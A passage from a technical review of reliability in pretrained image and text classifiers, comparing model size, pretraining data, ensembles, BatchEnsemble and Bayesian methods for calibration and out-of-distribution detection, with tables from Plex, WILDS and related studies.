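| Appearance (covariate shift) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-A, -C, -R and V2, ObjectNet, two video datasets | Scans from India |
| Classes (open-set recognition) | CIFAR-100 and SVHN | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Places365 | More severe disease |
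| Labels (label uncertainty) | CIFAR-10H | None | ImageNet ReaL-H | None |
| Mix of groups (subpopulation shift) | SP-CIFAR-10 | SP-CIFAR-100 | None | None |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The datasets with names ending in "-C" add corruptions such as blur and noise. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an older network misclassified. Researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet-V2 by following the original procedure. The video datasets test whether a prediction stays correct from one frame to the next. SVHN shows house numbers, and Places365 shows scenes.

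Another seven image datasets are small, with 1,880 to 8,144 training images each. They include textures, birds, cars, satellite pictures and tissue samples, and are used mainly in the few-shot tests.

The remaining three datasets contain text. MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other. WikipediaTalk has about 200,000 comments to check for toxicity. NaLUE, which Tran and colleagues assembled from three older datasets, has over 50,000 chatbot requests to sort into roughly 260 intents, such as ordering dinner through a particular service. One of the shifted text datasets, HANS, contains sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another because they share words.

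### One output for every test

Each finetuned copy has its own weights, so "a single model" means one pretrained network and one general recipe. The rule is strict about the output, so tests use a finetuned copy's class probabilities as they are, with no special score or tuning for each task. For example, calibration and open-set tests both use the highest class probability.

This suits a user who doesn't know in advance which problem will come up. But it also leaves some performance unused, as another experiment by Tran and colleagues shows. They tried detecting new classes with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the network's internal features instead of its probabilities. A feature vector $z$ is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer. The method finds the average vector $\mu_k$ of each known class, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that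 describes how vectors spread around those averages. An image's uncertainty is its distance from the nearest class:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

In tests of detecting CIFAR-10 images with models finetuned on CIFAR-100, this method raised the largest model's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.984. It raised the smallest model's from 0.864 to 0.923, higher than the 0.906 of a model four times its size scored with ordinary probabilities. The computation grows with the number of classes, and Tran and colleagues considered it too slow for ImageNet's 1,000.

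Choosing which version of a model to keep from training also involves a compromise, because the most accurate version may not be the best calibrated. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that tests calibration, abstention, open-set detection and performance under shift together. The library can save a separate version of the model for each score, or one version that does best on a chosen combination of scores. Only the second option fits Plex's aim of having one model for everything.

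### Model sizes and pretraining data

The image models are Vision Transformers (ViT), which divide a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The small, base and large versions have about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters. The text models build on T5, an earlier Google language model, and the corresponding versions have about 77 million, 250 million and 880 million parameters. Tran and Lakshminarayanan round the last figure up to 1 billion. All the models use an efficient form of ensembling, and some have a modified final layer.

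Tran and colleagues pretrained image models on either ImageNet-21K, a public collection with about 21,000 classes, or JFT, Google's much larger private collection of web images. The largest version of JFT had 4 billion images. The text models all started from published T5 weights, trained on hundreds of gigabytes of English web text, so the results on pretraining data concern images only. Google released only the models trained on public data, so outside researchers cannot check the JFT results directly.

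The Plex models are small by current standards. The largest image model in *DINOv3* (2025) has 7 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the large Plex image model.

### What larger models improved

| Result for the Plex image models | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set AUROC, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| Open-set AUROC, CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
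| Open-set AUROC, ImageNet against Places365 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.831 |
| Calibration AUROC, ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Calibration AUROC, CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.892 |
| AUROC with a perfect expert answering 0.5% of cases, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Increasing model size helped most clearly with open-set recognition. Separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 is difficult because both contain small web photographs of everyday things. The large model scored 0.954, but it also had a final layer designed for noisy labels, which the small and base models in this comparison lacked. Without that layer, it scored 0.940, so size accounts for most of the gain.

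Expected calibration error also fell from small to base to large, on both matched and shifted images. On matched images it averaged less than 2.5%, which left little room for improvement. The shifted average covers six datasets, but two of them, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H, are the original test images with new human labels. The average therefore only partly measures calibration on unfamiliar images.

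Calibration AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks correct answers above mistakes, improved less. On ImageNet it rose by only one percentage point from the small to the large model, and on CIFAR-10 the large model scored lower than the other two. The CIFAR-10 decline may not be real, because at over 99% accuracy the large model makes fewer than 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and these may be the hardest to recognise as mistakes.

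Results with the perfect expert improved with model size, but they didn't change when Tran and colleagues raised the share of referred cases from 0.5% to as much as 5%. This suggests that the gain came mostly from the larger models' own predictions rather than from a better choice of cases to refer.

Larger Plex models were also consistently more accurate on ImageNet-A, -C, -R and V2. *DINOv3* gives figures that show the same pattern for an older family of image models, DINOv2:

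| DINOv2 model | ImageNet with corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 87.3% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Base | 89.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% |
| Large | 89.7% | 79.1% | 64.7% |

The large model was 2.4 points more accurate than the small one on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 25.1 points more accurate on artistic renditions, so testing only on ordinary photographs would have missed most of the benefit of size. The small model had more room to improve on the renditions, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the large model made about 19% fewer errors on ordinary photographs and 55% fewer on renditions.

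The same source shows that factors other than size can also produce this improvement. The base model of SigLIP 2, a family of models that learn from images paired with text, scored 80.6% on ImageNet-R, slightly higher than DINOv2's large model. SigLIP 2's gains from size also shrank at the top of its range, where the large model scored 89.2% and the next size up scored 90.4%.

The text results are less uniform than the image results. On ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, the Plex models' prediction score rose from 0.913 for the small model to 0.965 for the large one. As with the images, size mattered more on the shifted data. The score on that data, HANS, rose from 0.590 to 0.803, with nearly all of the gain between the small and base models. But on rare chatbot requests in NaLUE, T5 models without the Plex changes scored lower as they grew, falling from 0.878 to 0.843. The Plex versions improved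 slightly, from 0.851 to 0.871, but the large one still scored just below the smallest T5 model without the changes. Tran and colleagues also found no consistent effect of size on calibration for the text subpopulations.

### What more pretraining data improved

To isolate the effect of data volume, Tran and colleagues pretrained the same kind of image model on 300 million or 4 billion JFT images. They then measured its accuracy on ImageNet after it had seen ten labelled examples of each class:

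| Pretraining images | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | 4 million steps | 8 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 72.1% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 4 billion | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.6% | Not reported |

Accuracy levelled off at 73.0% with 300 million pretraining images but reached 74.6% with 4 billion. Each training step used 4,096 images, so 4 million steps make about 55 passes through the smaller collection but only four through the larger one. New images still improved accuracy when more repetition no longer did.

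However, the extra images helped little without extra computation. After 1 million steps, 13 times as many images had added only 0.6 points. Tran and colleagues write that the model with 4 billion images "keeps improving", but doubling its training from 2 million to 4 million steps added just 0.2 points. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra images improved the model's confidence.

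Models pretrained on JFT had consistently lower calibration error than those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and they were more accurate on the shifted ImageNet datasets. On the video tests, a base model pretrained on JFT beat large models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. But JFT and ImageNet-21K differ in content and labels as well as size, so these gains may not come from the amount of data alone.

Detecting Places365 scenes was an exception. The large model pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.831 for the one pretrained on JFT. The true difference is probably a little larger, because the JFT model again had the layer for noisy labels and scored 0.827 without it. Models without any Plex changes showed the same pattern, scoring 0.838 with ImageNet-21K and 0.828 with JFT.

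The advantage was much larger when Tran and colleagues skipped finetuning and measured distances between the pretrained features. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the large JFT model had an AUROC of 0.690 and the large ImageNet-21K model had 0.902. A corrected distance, which subtracts how far an image is from the training data as a whole, narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.821 and 0.915. With both distances, the choice of pretraining data mattered more than moving from the base to the large model.

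Tran and colleagues suggest, in discussing other tests, that ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are more similar to ImageNet-21K than to JFT. That fits the Places365 result, since ImageNet's classes come from the same hierarchy as ImageNet-21K's. Features that already separate the known classes well would make it easier to detect a scene that belongs to none of them. But this similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because after finetuning the JFT models were better at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

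Later work suggests that larger models make the choice of detector less important. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a simple Mahalanobis detector with a more complex one called ReSCOPED, using features from DINOv3 models without finetuning or class labels. On a test with 200 ImageNet classes, the average gap in AUROC between the two detectors was 0.093 for the small model, 0.037 for the base model and 0.005 for the large one. A user with a large model may therefore not need the complex detector. Either detector may still not be good enough, since the paper reports that harder tests like this one remain difficult.

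### Data unlike the pretraining images

Tran and colleagues also compared the large image model's overall scores across finetuning datasets. They found no clear pattern between the scores and the number of training images, which ranged from 1,880 to 1.2 million, although they had expected it might matter. The model tended to score lowest on data that looked least like web photographs, including satellite pictures and samples of colorectal tissue. It also scored low on a dataset of pet breeds, most of which are missing from JFT even though JFT contains many pictures of pets.

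The Plex paper proposes that the distance between the pretraining data and the task matters more than the number of finetuning examples. The comparison across datasets supports this only weakly, because the datasets also differ in difficulty. The small ones mostly contribute few-shot results, while ImageNet also contributes results from full finetuning. A low score on tissue samples could therefore reflect a harder task or a different mix of tests.

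*Beyond Accuracy* offers a test of whether pretraining on images closer to the target task makes models more reliable. It compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. On clear satellite images, the specialised and general models were nearly equal, with average accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9% and calibration errors of 0.034 and 0.038, respectively. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, the specialised models became more overconfident than the general ones. On the two datasets where every model received the same colour images, the specialised models' calibration error under this cloud was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the general models.

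The paper suggests this happened because cloud and other corruptions changed the internal features of the specialised models less than those of the general models, and the specialised models' confidence hardly responded to the changes that did occur. Pretraining on satellite images may favour features that ignore disturbances. Such features would be useful if they still held the information needed for the task, but the specialised models lost about as much of that information as the general ones. They were also more likely to be wrong with over 90% confidence on images whose features had changed a lot. This evidence is correlational, and the two groups also differ in how the models learned, so the training images may not be the cause.

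Performance does not reliably improve with model size in specialised fields either. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found this when it tested DINOv3 models on several kinds of medical image. In detecting tumours on tissue slides, the small model did better than the base one, both on familiar slides and on slides from outside the training domain. These tests measured how well the models classified images and did not examine their confidence.

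### Calibration of newer models under shift

The Plex results, which could suggest that calibration under shift will improve as models grow, may not apply to models trained from scratch. When Roschewitz and colleagues later checked whether size explained the better calibration of their finetuned foundation models, they found that calibration tended to get worse with size in networks trained from scratch. A Vision Transformer that started from DINOv2's pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. These findings don't contradict Plex, whose models were all pretrained. Size may help only when a model has had enough data to make use of it, but the check included just one size of pretrained model, so it can't confirm this.

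*Beyond Overconfidence* shows how much the training method can matter when size and data are similar. It compared a ConvNeXt model with an older Vision Transformer, both base-sized and pretrained on versions of the large ImageNet collection. ConvNeXt was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (86.2% against 81.8%), but its calibration error was higher (0.094 against 0.038). The study found that ConvNeXt was underconfident, as were two other recent models, BEiT and EVA.

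On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, the calibration error of these three recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The recent models were underconfident, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to their confidence. Their advantage under shift therefore depends partly on underconfidence, which users may want to correct. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, the same correction increased calibration error under the two heaviest levels of image corruption, by 0.018 and 0.034. It had raised confidence to match accuracy on clean images, which left the model overconfident when corruption lowered its accuracy.

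The pattern also disappeared outside web photographs. When the researchers finetuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it does in older models. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet probably comes from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from network design. The Plex results may have a similar explanation. A collection of billions of web images probably includes many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R may differ from the finetuning data without being new to the pretrained model. Better results on it may then show that pretraining covered more of the test conditions, which would not help with truly new conditions.

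Results on clean images are a poor guide to how well calibrated a pretrained model will be under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked 16 models, including two from the DINOv3 family, on clean satellite images and again under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. It kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so its results may not carry over to fully finetuned models like Plex. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Some of that loss is unavoidable because cloud hides the ground. A reliable model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy, but almost every model became overconfident.

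The study used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between the model rankings on clear images and those under medium cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for calibration error. With 16 models, these figures are imprecise, but agreement declined with severity for all three types of corruption. The best model also depended on the type of corruption. Swin-Tiny, a small network pretrained on ordinary photographs, had the lowest calibration error under medium cloud, at 0.09, while every other model's error was above 0.2. Under motion blur of the same severity, Swin-Tiny was average, and a large Vision Transformer had less than half its calibration error.

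## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods still help once a model is pretrained?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods still improve many pretrained models, but how much they help depends on what they are compared with. Several finetuned image networks usually do better together than one network of the same size, but a single larger network that uses as much compute as the whole ensemble tends to do better still. With text classifiers, averaging several copies of one pretrained model often changes little.

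Researchers who seem to disagree about ensembles have often made different comparisons. Some compare an ensemble with one of its own members, so the ensemble uses several times as much computation. Others compare it with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. Results also depend on the task, because a method can improve the detection of unfamiliar classes without improving calibration.

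### How the cheaper methods work

Tran and colleagues built Plex around BatchEnsemble, a cheap imitation of a deep ensemble whose members share most of their weights. A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In BatchEnsemble, member $i$ uses the matrix

$$W_i=W_0\circ(r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where all members share $W_0$, each member has its own vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$, and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The product $r_i s_i^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, which means that two vectors determine all its entries. With $r=(1,2)$ and $s=(1,0.5)$, for example,

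$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\6&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A member can strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns of the shared matrix, but it can't change individual weights independently. This makes the members less varied and much smaller than separate networks. In the large Plex image model, one type of layer connects 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so its matrix has 4,194,304 weights. Each member adds only 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 numbers. Three members need 4,209,664 numbers in this layer, 0.4% more than a single network, while three separate networks need 12,582,912.

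BatchEnsemble also saves computation in Plex, which uses it only in the last two blocks of layers. In the large image model, which has 24 blocks, the first 22 run once per image, and each of the three ensemble members then runs the last two. This takes 28 block computations, compared with 72 for three separate networks.

Other methods change only the final layer. A Gaussian-process layer lowers the model's confidence on inputs that look unlike the training data. It starts from the features $h(x)$ that the network has computed and turns them into a new vector $\phi(x)=\cos(Wh(x)+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. Each class score is a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(x)$, and it has a variance of

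$$\mathrm{var}(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}(I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ contains the vectors of all the training examples. Suppose $\phi(x)$ has length 1 and the only training examples that overlap with it are 99 identical ones. The variance is then 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If no training example overlaps with it, the variance is 1. A larger variance makes the class probabilities more even.

The random features keep the computation manageable. An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, or about 1.4 trillion entries for ImageNet. With 1,000 random features, the matrix in the formula has a million. Lafage and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their software library because they are hard to scale to large models. This approximation reduces that problem. The original version of the method also constrains the network's earlier layers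 to preserve distances between inputs. Tran and colleagues found this unnecessary for pretrained models, whose features already reflect how similar two inputs are.

Plex's image models use a different final layer, designed for noisy labels. It treats the class scores as random, with a Gaussian distribution whose spread depends on the image. After training, the spread can be wide for pictures on which people often confuse "laptop" and "notebook", and narrow for a clear picture of a zebra. The layer therefore addresses data uncertainty rather than the knowledge uncertainty that the Gaussian-process layer addresses. With 1,000 classes, a full table of how each pair of scores varies together would have a million entries per image, so the layer uses a compressed version.

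Monte Carlo dropout needs no new weights, but it slows prediction, since ten runs take about ten times as long as one. Tran and colleagues tested it on text as an alternative to Plex, whose models use no dropout.

### What these changes added to Plex

Tran and colleagues ranked the large image models on 139 measurements and the text models on 54. Every method they tried had a better average rank than an unmodified model. The two combinations that became Plex had the best average ranks. Plex combines BatchEnsemble with the noisy-label layer for images and with the Gaussian-process layer for text.

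An average rank does not show how large a gain is, and some gains were small. Plex roughly halved the calibration error of an unchanged image model on matched test images, but that error was already low. The results for open-set recognition, given here as AUROC for large models pretrained on JFT, vary more:

| Change to the model | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ImageNet against Places365 |
|---|---|---|
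| None | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| Gaussian-process layer, finetuning only | 0.927 | 0.824 |
| Noisy-label layer, finetuning only | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| BatchEnsemble, finetuning only | 0.924 | 0.822 |
| BatchEnsemble, pretraining and finetuning | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Deep ensemble, finetuning only | 0.940 | 0.831 |
| Deep ensemble, pretraining and finetuning | 0.946 | 0.834 |
| Plex (BatchEnsemble throughout, noisy-label layer in finetuning) | 0.954 | 0.831 |

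On the CIFAR test, the noisy-label layer alone did as well as a deep ensemble of separately pretrained networks, with little more compute than one network needs. On Places365, no method changed the score by more than 0.006, whereas going from the base to the large Plex model had raised it by 0.030.

The choice of uncertainty score made a bigger difference than any of these methods. Replacing the highest class probability with the Mahalanobis distance raised the unchanged model's AUROC on the CIFAR test from 0.929 to 0.982, close to the deep ensemble's 0.987 with the same distance. On Places365, the unchanged model reached 0.880 when Tran and colleagues used its largest raw class score, before conversion into a probability. The deep ensemble's best result there was 0.863, using the entropy of its prediction. If the only goal is to detect new classes, another score is therefore worth trying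 before building an ensemble.

BatchEnsemble worked best when used in both pretraining and finetuning. On ImageNet, this version beat the finetuning-only version on all three metrics compared. A likely reason is that an ordinary pretrained network supplies only the shared matrix. Finetuning then has to train each member's own vectors from random values, on much less data than pretraining used.

The final layers, by contrast, brought roughly no extra benefit when used in pretraining, even though the noisy-label layer improved performance on the JFT pretraining data itself. Finetuning replaces the final layer, so whatever the old one had learned about noisy labels is lost. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model can therefore add such a layer without repeating the pretraining.

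### One larger network or several smaller ones

Four small Plex image models have 88 million parameters in total, almost exactly as many as one base model. Four base models have 348 million, compared with 325 million for one large model. Each step up in size also took about four times the computation, so Plex allows a fair comparison between four models of one size and a single model of the next size up.

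The single larger model tended to perform better in that comparison. But when model size was held fixed, adding ensemble members consistently improved results for small, base and large models, so a user who already has the largest network available can still benefit from ensembling several copies of it.

Tran and colleagues made this comparison on their overall reliability score and on ImageNet accuracy, so an ensemble of smaller networks might still do better on an individual task. The advantage of a large pretrained network also depends on the data. On the American eye scans, for example, an ensemble of smaller networks trained from scratch was more accurate than the large Plex model.

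A model can also be made larger by adding parameters without using all of them for every input, as in a mixture-of-experts model. The version that Tran and colleagues tested has 32 alternative sub-networks, called experts, in some of its layers, and sends each patch of an image to only a few of them. It learned better from few labels than an ordinary Vision Transformer, with an adaptation score of 85.75 out of 100 against 84.65, but its uncertainty score was lower, at 91.97 against 92.71. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of four mixture-of-experts models scored 93.51 for uncertainty, higher than either single model.

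Researchers must measure model size and compute to compare methods at equal levels of both, but many report only accuracy and calibration. The library by Lafage and colleagues also counts a model's parameters and arithmetic operations. Users can combine methods in it, for example by building an ensemble whose members each use Monte Carlo dropout.

### Why a shared starting point weakens an ensemble

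An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues started each member from different random weights, but finetuned members often start from the same pretrained weights, so they may stay similar.

Tran and colleagues compared both kinds of ensemble, using four ordinary Vision Transformers:

| Model | Prediction score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
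| One network | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four networks finetuned from one checkpoint | 91.41 | 92.83 |
| Four networks, each pretrained separately | 91.99 | 93.44 |

When all its members started from the same checkpoint, the ensemble kept about a third of the improvement in prediction and a sixth of the improvement in uncertainty. Most of the benefit came from the separate pretraining runs, which few users could afford to repeat. A method that uses less compute, training several small groups of experts inside one network, scored 91.44 and 92.77, about the same as the shared-checkpoint ensemble.

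This may explain the clear gains that Roschewitz and colleagues found, since their ensembles mixed different pretrained models. A user can do the same without any pretraining by downloading several models from different developers, but must still run all of them.

### Ensembles of text classifiers

The problem is clearer in the Plex experiments on text, where all the models started from the same published T5 weights. On ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, the base-sized deep ensemble and a single unchanged model both had a selective-prediction score of 0.961. A single model with a Gaussian-process layer scored 0.968, and Monte Carlo dropout and Plex both scored 0.973.

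An ensemble of models with Gaussian-process layers did best, at 0.975, and led almost every comparison on MNLI and on the chatbot requests in NaLUE. It used ten times as much memory and computation as the efficient methods, but on MNLI it improved on Plex by only 0.002.

Dropout did well on two other tasks. It ranked first on toxic comments, where most examples have the same label. When testing moved from Wikipedia comments to news comments, dropout scored 0.862 for selective prediction, compared with 0.860 for the unchanged model and 0.852 for the compute-heavy ensemble. The second task was recognising chatbot requests that resemble supported ones but ask for something the system cannot do. Dropout's AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.916 for the compute-heavy ensemble, 0.884 for the plain deep ensemble and 0.877 for one unchanged model.

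Tran and colleagues conclude that the choice of method affects a text model's uncertainty more than its size does. Their selective-prediction scores on HANS, the sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, do not fit this conclusion well:

| Model size | No changes | Monte Carlo dropout | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.677 |
| Base | 0.811 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Large | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.876 |

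The Plex changes made the small model worse, helped the base model a great deal and made almost no difference to the large one. The large model without the changes also scored slightly higher than the base model with them. On this dataset, size mattered at least as much as method, and a test at only one size could have made Plex look harmful, very helpful or ineffective.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, reached a similar result on ensembles with a wider range of models. They tested 120 combinations of pretrained model, model size, uncertainty method and finetuning objective. The models were BERT and four of its relatives, pretrained on 16 to 161 gigabytes of text. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence.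 Each task also had a shifted test set. For example, models trained on film reviews were tested on restaurant reviews.

Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs and then ensembles of five models. A Bayesian final layer, which learns a distribution over its weights, made calibration worse. Unlike temperature scaling, ensembles also reduced the number of wrong predictions.

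Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ensembles did poorly because their members all started from one checkpoint. They did not test this directly, which they could have done by mixing their five types of model in one ensemble. The Plex results make the explanation more plausible. Xiao and colleagues also rank the methods only by calibration error and accuracy. The ranking may not hold for selective prediction, because temperature scaling does little to change which answers a model is least sure of.

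Xiao and colleagues recommend a larger model with temperature scaling for users who can use more computation. The large versions, with about three times as many parameters as the base versions, made fewer errors on both familiar and shifted data and were better calibrated on shifted data. On familiar data, their calibration was slightly worse in two of the three tasks. These results support using larger models, but the study did not compare a large model with an ensemble of base models that required the same computation, so it does not show which is the better use of that computation.

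### Images and text under realistic shifts

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared Bayesian methods and ensembles on six of the ten datasets in WILDS, a collection with distribution shifts that arise in real use, such as photographs from new locations. For five of the six, the researchers finetuned pretrained networks. The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, a much smaller dataset than the one used to pretrain Plex. The text network was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

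The table shows their results on the shifted test data. The ensembles had four members for the toxicity task and five for the others.

| Task | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | 70.8% | 75.2% | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| Land use in satellite images | 51.8% | 56.9% | 0.353 | 0.128 |
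| Genetic treatments in images of cells | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 65.5% | 65.9% | 0.067 | 0.058 |

Ensembles helped on all three image tasks but barely made a difference on text, even though the text networks had room to improve. On the group of comments where the single network did worst, it was right only 42.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.353, compared with 41.9% and 0.349 for the ensemble.

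Seligmann and colleagues also suspect that the text ensembles failed because their members started close together. But the networks in each image ensemble also started from a shared checkpoint and initially differed only in their new final layers. Training length does not explain the difference between the text and image results either, since the camera-trap networks received 97,000 updates and the toxicity networks 84,000.

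One possible explanation is that finetuning moved the weights of the image networks further. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was three to ten times higher. Their tasks, which used satellite images and stained cells, were also less like the web photographs in their pretraining data. Ensemble members that have to change more have more opportunity to become different from one another. Seligmann and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that the failure on text may be specific to DistilBERT. The matching results from T5 and the BERT family make that less likely.

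The networks for the sixth dataset, which estimated household wealth in African regions from satellite images, were not pretrained. An ensemble raised the correlation with the true values from 0.487 to 0.520 in urban or rural areas, whichever was harder, but both figures had margins of error of about ±0.075. The improvement in calibration was clearer. Seligmann and colleagues measured how often the true value fell inside the model's stated range, and the ensemble reduced the average gap between the expected and actual frequencies from 0.382 to 0.283. A Bayesian relative of BatchEnsemble, which learns a distribution over the two vectors, reduced it further to 0.212. It took 3.9 times as long to train as one network, compared with five times for the ensemble.

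### Bayesian methods on the same data

Variational inference in the final layers improved accuracy on text the most. It learns an average and a variance for each weight and predicts with several random draws of the weights. It raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 42.0% to 53.7%, and average accuracy on product reviews from 65.5% to 69.5%. Training took about twice as long as for one ordinary network, which is less than an ensemble takes.

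But the model was more overconfident, which raised its calibration error on the reviews from 0.067 to 0.154. Xiao and colleagues also found that the same kind of layer made language models less well calibrated. They did not find a similar gain in accuracy across their tasks, so the improvement on WILDS may depend on the data. Variational inference also failed on the cell images, where accuracy fell from 8.3% to 3.8%, and changing its settings did not fix this.

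SWAG, another Bayesian method, saves the network's weights at intervals near the end of training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and averages the predictions of networks drawn at random from it. On camera-trap photographs, Seligmann and colleagues found that macro F1, a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, rose from 0.280 for one ordinary network to 0.302 with SWAG and 0.312 with a deep ensemble. SWAG therefore achieved about two-thirds of the ensemble's gain and took 1.5 times as long to train as one network. However, it reduced calibration error only from 0.140 to 0.117, and because it used ten draws for each prediction, it needed more computation to make predictions than a five-member ensemble.

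The best F1 score, 0.337, came from an ensemble of SWAG models, which combines ensembling with a Bayesian method. Across the image tasks, however, Seligmann and colleagues judge that Bayesian members usually improve an ensemble only a little.

They also tested whether better Bayesian approximations explain better results. On CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions, they compared each method's predictions with those from a computationally intensive sampling method that should come close to the true posterior. Single models with SWAG or Monte Carlo dropout came closer than deep ensembles did, but deep ensembles were more accurate than either on the WILDS images. Closeness to the posterior is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best under shift. The evidence is limited because the CIFAR-10 networks were small and not pretrained, and other researchers have questioned whether the samples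 represent the true posterior.

### Averaging makes a model less confident

Ensembles improve calibration partly because averaging lowers confidence. For any input, the highest class probability in the average cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities:

$$\max_k\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k\mid x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_m(k\mid x).$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its confidence equals their average confidence only if some class is a top choice of every member. Otherwise, the ensemble is less confident. For example, if one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the members' average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble predicts 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging usually raises accuracy too. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both improve calibration if the members were overconfident and worsen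 it if they were underconfident.

To separate the two cases, Seligmann and colleagues use a signed calibration error, which removes the absolute value from ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big).$$

$M$ is again the number of bins. The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means the model is overconfident on average. The sum can be zero for a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, so they also report ordinary ECE.

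On the camera-trap photographs, sECE was −0.140 for one network and −0.015 for the ensemble. Average confidence, calculated from these figures and the accuracies, was 84.8% for the single network and 76.7% for the ensemble. The ensemble narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by 12.5 points, 8.1 from lower confidence and 4.4 from higher accuracy. Temperature scaling could have lowered a single network's confidence with almost no extra computation, but it could not have improved its accuracy.

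Averaging models can also lower their confidence too much. The Laplace approximation is a Bayesian method that fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network's final layer. On the same photographs, one network with this method was overconfident by 5.2 points, while an ensemble of such networks was underconfident by 4.6. On product reviews, SWAG was already underconfident by 3.1 points, and averaging several SWAG models increased this to 4.0.

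*Beyond Overconfidence* found that several recent pretrained image networks are underconfident on photographs similar to their training data. Because averaging predictions tends to lower confidence, ensembles of these networks could well be less calibrated than a single network, unless users apply temperature scaling after the averaging. An ensemble's calibration therefore depends on how confident its members already were, so a gain for one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

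### The same ensemble can help on one task and not another

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) argues that a single, simple network can outperform more complex uncertainty methods. The model learns a prototype (a typical feature vector) for each class, classifies images by comparing them with the prototypes, and then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods.

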